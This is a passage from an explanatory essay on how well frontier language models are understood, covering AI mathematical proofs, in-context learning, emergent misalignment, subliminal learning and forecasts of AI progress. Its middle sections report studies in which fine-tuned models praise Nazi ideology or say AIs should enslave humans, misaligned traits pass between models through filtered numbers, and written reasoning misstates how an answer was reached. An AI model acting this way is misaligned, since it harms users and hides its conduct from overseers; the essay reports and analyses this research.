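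The difference between sharpening and adding also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It would need about ten billion attempts, on average, to succeed once. If training raises the chance per step to 90%, the model will succeed in about 35% of attempts. Training would then make the proof achievable in practice, even though the model could already get each step right some of the time. Yue and colleagues themselves note that with enough attempts, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

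### A mathematical result from 2026

Recent mathematics provides a harder test of these claims than benchmarks do, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing four points at the corners of a unit square gives four such pairs, but placing them at the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Erdős conjectured that for large *n*, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

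On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how the model constructed arrangements with more pairs than Erdős had thought possible. It used class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for other purposes. The model was general-purpose, not built for mathematics. Nine mathematicians checked the argument, and one of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation.

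This disproves the strong version of the storage claim, since no training text could have contained the answer. It also counts against the idea that a model can only give the most common view in its data, because mathematicians had believed the conjecture for 80 years. Defenders of the deflationary view can reply that the model only recombined tools that were already known. That may be true, but mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known tools. If recombining patterns can settle an 80-year-old problem, describing models this way doesn't imply much of a limit on what they can do.

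According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem in one shot. Park stresses that experts then had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before other mathematicians could build on it. In these accounts, experts contributed mainly after the model had found the proof, so the result is good evidence of what a model can discover without an expert's guidance.

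People contributed to the two results at different stages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem in one shot. Park stresses that experts then had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before other mathematicians could build on it. Alpöge was involved in the Riemann proof while it was still taking shape, and in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) he describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but the unit distance result is therefore better evidence of what a model can discover without an expert's guidance.

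### Why a correct proof doesn't reveal how the model found it

A proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, and the result is the same whether the steps came from insight, retrieval or blind search. The finished proof also needn't resemble the process that produced it. Mathematicians, for example, usually leave failed attempts out of the proofs they publish.

The model's published reasoning may not show how it solved the unit distance problem. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI released only a summary of that reasoning, which two people had rewritten with the help of another model. Even the original text might not have described the computation accurately. When Claude added two numbers, for example, it described the method taught in school but had used a different one.

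Other experiments raise similar doubts. When the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct reasoning texts with wrong or irrelevant ones, its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. A team at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes work as well as readable reasoning. In a study of open reasoning models, 30% to 60% of the written steps barely affected the answer. The researchers Quanta interviewed accept that such findings may not apply to the newest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says some well-known failures that Apple researchers reported in 2025 came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 don't have.

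Kambhampati suspects that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written steps make the model more likely to produce something useful from what it learned in training. This could explain why meaningless text sometimes helps, and why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers used in training.

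The hypothesis is hard to test on the unit distance proof because OpenAI hasn't released the model or its training data. With access to both, researchers could search the data for similar arguments. They could also change the model's internal representation of an intermediate result and see whether the later steps changed as the logic required. If the steps did change that way, the model would be using the result in its reasoning, not just reproducing the form of a proof.

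Whether the models only reproduce statistical patterns matters less in mathematics, where others can check the proof, than in fields without such a check. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems in those fields too.

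## Whether surprising behaviours were explained afterwards

Language models have surprised their developers with odd behaviours as well as proofs. For each surprise, we can ask whether anyone predicted it, whether researchers later explained it with ideas they already had, and whether the explanation led to a new prediction that held. The last question matters because researchers can adjust an explanation to fit a result they already know, but they can't do this with a result they haven't seen.

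### Learning from examples in the prompt

In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it would supply the French. This ability, called in-context learning, was only partly a surprise, because OpenAI had seen a weak form of it in GPT-2 and expected it to improve with size. OpenAI extrapolated this from GPT-2's behaviour rather than deducing it from how the model was trained.

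The best-tested explanation involves induction heads, which are attention units that continue a pattern by copying. Suppose a text mentions "Zelda Okafor" and later repeats "Zelda". A unit in an early layer has added a record of the preceding token to each token's list of numbers, so "Okafor" carries a record of "Zelda". The induction head, in a later layer, uses that record to locate "Okafor" and raises its probability as the next token. This works even for a name that never occurred in the training data.

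Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, call induction heads a success story. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form abruptly early in training, just as models get better at using their context. If the heads cause the improvement, changing when the heads can form should change when models improve. Ordinary one-layer models can't form them, because the copying they do takes two steps. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models also improved suddenly.

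The evidence that induction heads explain in-context learning is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early on, which isn't the same as learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt reported in 2025 that a different kind of attention head, which represents the task itself, matters more for learning from examples, especially in larger models. Biderman and colleagues add that models rely less on induction heads once they have memorised a task in their weights.

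Another account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed that a model learns in pretraining that each text follows some hidden theme *c*, and that it uses the prompt to infer which one:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt},c)\,P(c\mid\text{prompt})$$

Suppose 90% of lists of number pairs follow the rule "add two" and the other 10% follow "double it". The pair 2 → 4 fits both rules equally well, so it doesn't change the odds. The pair 5 → 10 might have a probability of 90% under doubling and 1% under adding two, since it would then be a mistake. Seeing it changes the odds from 9 to 1 against doubling to 10 to 1 in favour.

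This fits a finding by Min and colleagues that replacing the answers in a prompt's examples with random ones often barely hurts performance, as if the examples mainly served to identify the task. Under a strict version of the account, a language model is Bayesian, so if it extends a text with its own samples and predicts again, its new predictions should on average equal its old one. But Falck, Wang and Holmes found in 2024 that several language models violated this condition.

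The third account treats in-context learning as gradient descent that happens inside the network while it reads the prompt. Let a one-weight model start at *w* = 0 and take one step on examples (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), with half the squared error as its loss. Its prediction for a new input *x* is then

$$w_{\text{new}}\,x = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x)$$

Attention also computes this if we leave out the step that converts match scores into shares. Here *x* is the query, each *xᵢ* is a key and each *yᵢ* is a value. For the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, a new input of 4 and η = 0.2, both calculations give 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 12. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that small transformers trained on such problems learn something very close to this.

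Real language models fit this explanation less well. Their answers often depend on the order of the examples, which doesn't affect the sum above. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared the two processes in a model with 7 billion weights and found that the two changed its output in different ways.

The three accounts don't entirely conflict, because the Bayesian one describes the problem a model solves and the other two describe procedures for solving it. But nobody has combined them into a theory that fits large models, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to explain within one framework.

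### Insecure code and villainous answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported a stranger result in February 2025, later published as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But it sometimes answered harmless questions by praising Nazi ideology or asserting that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

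Betley and colleagues ran three controls, and none produced similar behaviour. They trained one model to write secure code, another not to refuse harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. The code itself therefore can't be the whole cause, and they suggest that the apparent intent behind it matters. The effect also occurred when they started from a model that had only been pretrained, so it doesn't depend on a developer's post-training.

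Betley and colleagues write that their findings were "surprising even to researchers in the field". AI safety experts also failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026).

An explanation came within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after this kind of fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

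On their account, a model learns in pretraining to write in the voices of many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious voice because that voice makes such code more likely, and this also strengthens the character's other habits. The model could instead have learned only to write insecure code. Intelligibberish describes experiments in which the general solution, a malicious voice on all topics, reached a lower loss and withstood disturbances better than this narrow one. This resembles the explanation that grokking occurs because the general solution needs smaller weights.

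To test the account, Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, which made the model misaligned, and weakened it in the fine-tuned models, which suppressed their misalignment. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, but the model gave no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Retraining a misaligned model on fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%.

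Other researchers have since found similar features in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening random features had almost no effect. However, only about a fifth of the features selected as promising caused misalignment, so a feature's label was a poor guide to its effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature with the opposite effect. This "assistant persona" feature becomes less active in misaligned models, and strengthening it brought their misalignment below 1%.

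*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after very few good examples largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could be made misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The quick recovery OpenAI found may have had a different cause, but this result is a reason to repeat OpenAI's experiment with matched lengths. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, so explaining the overall rate may leave much of the behaviour unexplained.

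Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to an advance prediction. They could predict how aligned a model's answers to test questions would be after fine-tuning by using its internal activity on the same questions before fine-tuning. But they already knew that fine-tuning would cause misalignment, and predicted only on which questions it would be worst.

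### A preference passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano a standing instruction to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything but digits, spaces and basic punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these texts. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

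Misalignment spread in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Almost 10% of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. Putting the owl teacher's numbers in a model's prompt did not pass on the trait, so the transfer did not depend on a hidden message that the model could already decode.

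Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that shows how such a transfer can happen. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes a small step, εΔ_T, that lowers its loss on some task, such as naming owls. Let **g** be the gradient of the network's output for an unrelated input. The teacher's output for that input changes by about ε(**g**·Δ_T). If the student then takes a gradient step to match the new output, using half the squared error, it moves in the direction Δ_S = ε(**g**·Δ_T)**g**. Comparing the two directions gives

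$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \varepsilon\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\Delta_T)^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the input. Unless the two directions are perpendicular, a small enough step also lowers the student's loss on the owl task.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student network each have two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, which start at 1. Each network's owl score is *w*₁ + *w*₂ and its output for a request for numbers is 3*w*₁ − *w*₂, so both start at 2. The teacher's weights then rise to 1.1, which raises its owl score and number output to 2.2. The student is trained only on the teacher's number output. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes its weights to 1.06 and 0.98, and its number output now matches the teacher's. Its owl score has also risen by 0.04, a fifth of the teacher's gain, although nothing in its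 training data was about owls and its second weight moved away from the teacher's.

Nobody seems to have predicted the effect in language models, but there was a close precedent. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues trained a student on a teacher's full outputs for every handwritten digit except 3, and the student learned to recognise 3s. Cloud and colleagues later gave a small digit classifier extra, meaningless outputs and trained a student to match only those outputs, on random noise. The student learned to recognise digits quite accurately, provided it had started from the same weights as the teacher or had first learned to imitate the untrained teacher. The theorem gives reason to expect this result.

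However, the theorem covers only one small step towards the teacher's full output, whereas the language models were trained for many steps on sampled and filtered text. It also gives only the direction of the change, so it can't explain why the rate for owls rose as far as 60%, or why the open model Qwen2.5-7B passed on a preference for cats but not for kangaroos.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts with different weights, because the student then spends most of its training copying how the teacher behaved before it learned to like owls. Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between different models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started with the same weights. The theorem shows only that shared starting weights are enough for transfer in one small training step, and newer experiments contradict the claim that they are necessary.

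*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small open models that differed in known ways. In the Pythia family, 97% of students that started from the same model as their teacher came to favour the animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Starting from the same model therefore made transfer much stronger in Pythia, but some transfer happened without it.

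Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the transfer to the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often each number appeared. In Pythia, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, but in another family of models only 5 to 36% did.

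Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, think that the carrier is meaningless noise in the weights. In a good test of this, they added random noise to both teacher and student, reasoning that it would strengthen the effect if they were right and weaken it if the numbers had a real connection to the animal. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits form consistent clusters. If the link between animals and numbers were purely random, there would be no reason for similar traits to transfer in similar ways.

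### Why villains on the web don't have the same effect

One finding from August 2026 is still unexplained. If emergent misalignment comes from characters in a model's pretraining data, fine-tuning on text about those characters should cause it. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. They turned the best matches into question-and-answer pairs, kept the human authors' wording almost unchanged, and fine-tuned three models on them.

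The models mostly became incoherent instead of misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. But training on questions and answers that another model wrote, inspired by the same documents, produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Similar pairs inspired by random documents produced about 4% misaligned answers in the same model, so the villainous content contributed.

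Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the question-and-answer format or from something about model-written text. They suggest that fine-tuning may only attach an existing character to the assistant's role, and that model-written text does this more efficiently. If so, villainous answers that people wrote as replies to users should work too, but nobody had reported that experiment.

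### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

| Behaviour | Predicted? | Explained with known ideas? | New prediction that held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Partly, from GPT-2 | Partly, in three ways | Yes, one-layer models improved when they could form induction heads |
| Emergent misalignment | No | Largely, by personas | Yes, similar features controlled it in other models |
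| Subliminal learning | No, but there was a precedent | Yes, for a shared start | Yes, a student learned digits from noise |
| Weak effect of human-written villain text | No | Not yet | None so far |

These cases don't support the view that frontier models can't be explained. The explanations used calculus, probability and the idea that a network reuses what it has already learned. Each explanation also led to experiments that could have shown it was wrong, so it did more than redescribe the results.

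But familiar principles can often explain opposite results. If fine-tuning on insecure code had affected only the model's code, researchers could have said that the model had learned a narrow skill from narrow data, and that would have sounded just as reasonable. To predict the broader effect that actually occurred, they would have needed to know beforehand which solution training would favour, and general principles didn't provide that information.

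Many respected sciences explain things they couldn't have predicted, which is a common and fair reply to anyone who thinks that only prediction counts as understanding. Biologists, for example, can explain why a species has a long beak, but they couldn't have predicted it a million years earlier. Biology has also made successful predictions. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues use this example to argue that AI researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely commit to predictions before training.

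Some behaviours were predicted before they were observed. Researchers working on the Pythia models predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it met late in training. Their first experiments did not find this effect, but later work with better methods did. It is still an open problem to predict, before training a large model, which passages it will memorise.

Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study how behaviours form during training, instead of mainly correcting them afterwards. A developer would first learn to predict a property of the finished model, then to adjust training when it is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the property. They say these abilities are signs of understanding but not the same as understanding.

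Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes small models that first predict words from their overall frequency, then from the preceding word, and then from increasingly long stretches of text. Trott's own group studied how models distinguish the meaning of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from its meaning in "friendly lamb". In a very small Pythia model, certain attention units began to focus on the informative adjective just as the model learned to separate the two meanings. Switching those units off made the model worse at this, but only after that point in training. In larger models, other units could partly compensate for their loss.

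One objection is that developers don't need such a theory because they have made enormous progress by trial and error. Biderman and colleagues accept the progress but reply that a fix found this way may not carry over to the next model. Another objection is that safety problems are too urgent to wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick fixes are often necessary, and propose studying training at the same time.

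Both replies are reasonable, but they don't show that the programme would have predicted emergent misalignment. Researchers who study training still have to decide which behaviours to track, and before 2025 few people would have thought to teach a model to write insecure code and then ask it about ruling the world.

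## What each view implies for forecasting

Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment, but many people have forecast how fast AI overall will improve. Their forecasts depend partly on how they see the models. If frontier models are familiar methods at a larger scale, progress should follow its past trend as long as compute and research effort keep growing. If familiar methods have known limits, progress should stall when models reach them. If nobody yet understands the models, forecasters should allow for progress much slower or much faster than the trend.

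### Who expected what

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviews 18 months of forecasts, including his own, which relied mostly on trends. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, would all keep working through 2028. On a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that if recent trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade".

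Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, expected much less. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress on unsolved mathematics, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, predicted that models would "return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027", because scaling up reinforcement learning had required little extra compute and would soon require much more. Doing ten times as much reinforcement learning raises a developer's total training compute by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half.

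The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini thinks most forecasters are too sure of themselves. In 2025 he published the ranges that people had given him for questions about AI in 2027. Each range was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could contain it.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR also warned of "the possibility of substantial model error" in its own best-known forecast. That forecast is based on an AI model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long skilled people take) at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024".

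People can also think AI is ordinary without thinking it is predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
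| Most forecasters: models reach a three-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 (a Millennium Prize problem) |

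Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who took their six-month forecasts to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

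Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but the median for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. He adds that his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may be too high.

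Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how fast a percentage can rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale.

FrontierMath shows how much the second point matters. The best score was 2% before OpenAI's o3 and 40.7% at the end of 2025, a rise of 3.5 in log-odds over roughly a year. Another nine months at that pace would bring the score to 91%, close to the 94% that models reached. But o3 had scored 24%, and starting from there, the same calculation gives 55%. We know that 2% is the better starting point only because we have seen the result, so the 91% figure is a retrodiction.

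Some tests have no trend for forecasters to extend. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all of the environments and that frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If scores had risen from 1% at FrontierMath's 2025 pace, they would have reached only about 10% by November. The gap between the two setups also shows that the software around a model can greatly affect its score.

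People who expected limits have been poor at predicting when progress would stop, but better at predicting where it would be slow. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear speed-up on three of four measures, all three weighted towards mathematics and programming. It found no speed-up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training.

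*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests, which include tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

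*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its real research work and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious objection to reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against that reading. The gap is weaker evidence of a limit, because METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, but that is only four months.

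The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not appeared by November 2026, though the forecast period still has a year left.

### Two years at different speeds

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years (2^(24/7)), and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold (2⁶). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) supports an even wider range, with three doubling times that depend on where the trend starts. The last column applies each one to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025.

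| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 290-fold | 1,600 hours |

At 40 hours a week, these horizons are a little under two weeks, about six weeks and about nine months of work. Someone planning for AI that can do a month's work unaided would draw very different conclusions from the first and third rows.

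The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older set gave a doubling time of 165 days from 2023, which means 21-fold growth in two years instead of 48-fold, although the models were mostly the same. METR measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the new set and estimated the rest. By May 2026, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

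It is also hard to tell from a trend when it will end. Suppose progress follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. When the curve has reached a tenth of its final height, it is only 10% below the original exponential. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, so nobody could have noticed a 10% gap. METR doesn't fit S-shaped curves to its data because tiny differences in the early part produce very different ceilings.

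Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity on a finite date, and judged each by how well it predicted later data. Two separate straight lines did best on the three measures that had sped up, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. But several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

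### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI itself may now be changing the trend. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

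Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, so progress without this help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

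Mertens and colleagues expected better methods to matter less. They attributed 80 to 90% of frontier performance to training compute, and warned that progress at the frontier might slow significantly if compute grew more slowly. METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with their view of how much methods contribute, though it doesn't test their warning about slower compute growth.

Suppose compute had supplied 80% of Anthropic's earlier progress and better methods 20%. To double the total without faster growth in compute, methods would have to contribute 120% of the old total, six times as much as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would have to speed up only about 2.5 to 3 times, which implies that they had supplied between half and two thirds of the earlier progress. A sixfold speed-up within a year seems implausible, so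 either the MIT study's share doesn't apply to reasoning models, which the study left out, or METR's estimate is too high.

Cotra then estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Developing new methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. She writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. That extrapolation is based on about a year of faster progress at one company.

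Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the more limited conclusion that if extra labour has already doubled the pace, a shortage of compute for experiments can't be as severe a bottleneck as some economists believed. It could still become that severe later, and some improvements may only work in models larger than anyone can yet train.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's recent speed-up. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistance then. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

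Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers another possibility, that Anthropic's models made a single jump and then kept improving at the old pace. He accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. They don't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because nostalgebraist accepts the faster pace and disputes only its cause. The faster pace surprised many specialists. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

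### Whether a good forecast shows understanding

A trend can be accurate before anyone can explain it, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion were before Newton. Forecasts based on AI trends can predict when models will reach a given benchmark score, but not the effect of halving a developer's compute or of training models on tasks that no program can check.

Amodei says that nobody understands how these models work, yet company leaders like him made some of the better forecasts. They had seen unreleased models and they decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they could forecast well without being able to explain what happens inside the network. An accurate trend forecast is therefore evidence that the forecaster understands the models at an aggregate level, but it is weak evidence even of that if the forecaster can't say what would break the trend.

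*METR Time Horizons* made a riskier forecast by giving a cause for the slowdown it predicted. It also described what might prevent a slowdown, including AI that speeds up research inside the companies. It guessed that models would need time horizons of about six months to double the pace of research and development, and that they would reach this level in early 2028 if the trend continued. METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic came more than a year before that date. This counts against the forecast, but it is more informative than another point on a trend line because it suggests which assumption was wrong.

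Forecasts with wide uncertainty are harder to score, because a very wide range is nearly always right but rarely useful. The outcome fell inside Todd's range in three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too low. This suggests that forecasters needed more room above their estimates than below. If forecasters who have corrected for the faster trend now miss in both directions, the case for wide ranges will be stronger. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he made that correction in late 2025, which is some evidence against the need for wide ranges.

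A slowdown in compute growth would test both the trend view and the MIT result. If progress slowed roughly in proportion, both would look right. Steady progress would mean that better methods, perhaps found with AI's help, could replace extra compute. The best evidence on the limits view would come from tasks without automatic checks. If models trained with far more reinforcement learning still can't design an evaluation that METR's staff would use, the limit is probably real.

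The explanations for Anthropic's acceleration are also testable. If AI assistance is responsible, OpenAI should speed up a second time once its internal models help its researchers as much as Claude helps Anthropic's. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI has already had its speed-up, and Anthropic's progress should stay at its new pace.

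## What each view implies for safety

People can forecast what AI models will be able to do without knowing whether the models will do what people want. Researchers call a model aligned if it has the aims its developers intended, and misaligned if it has others. How hard people expect alignment to be depends partly on how well they think the models can be explained.

### Studying alignment on existing systems

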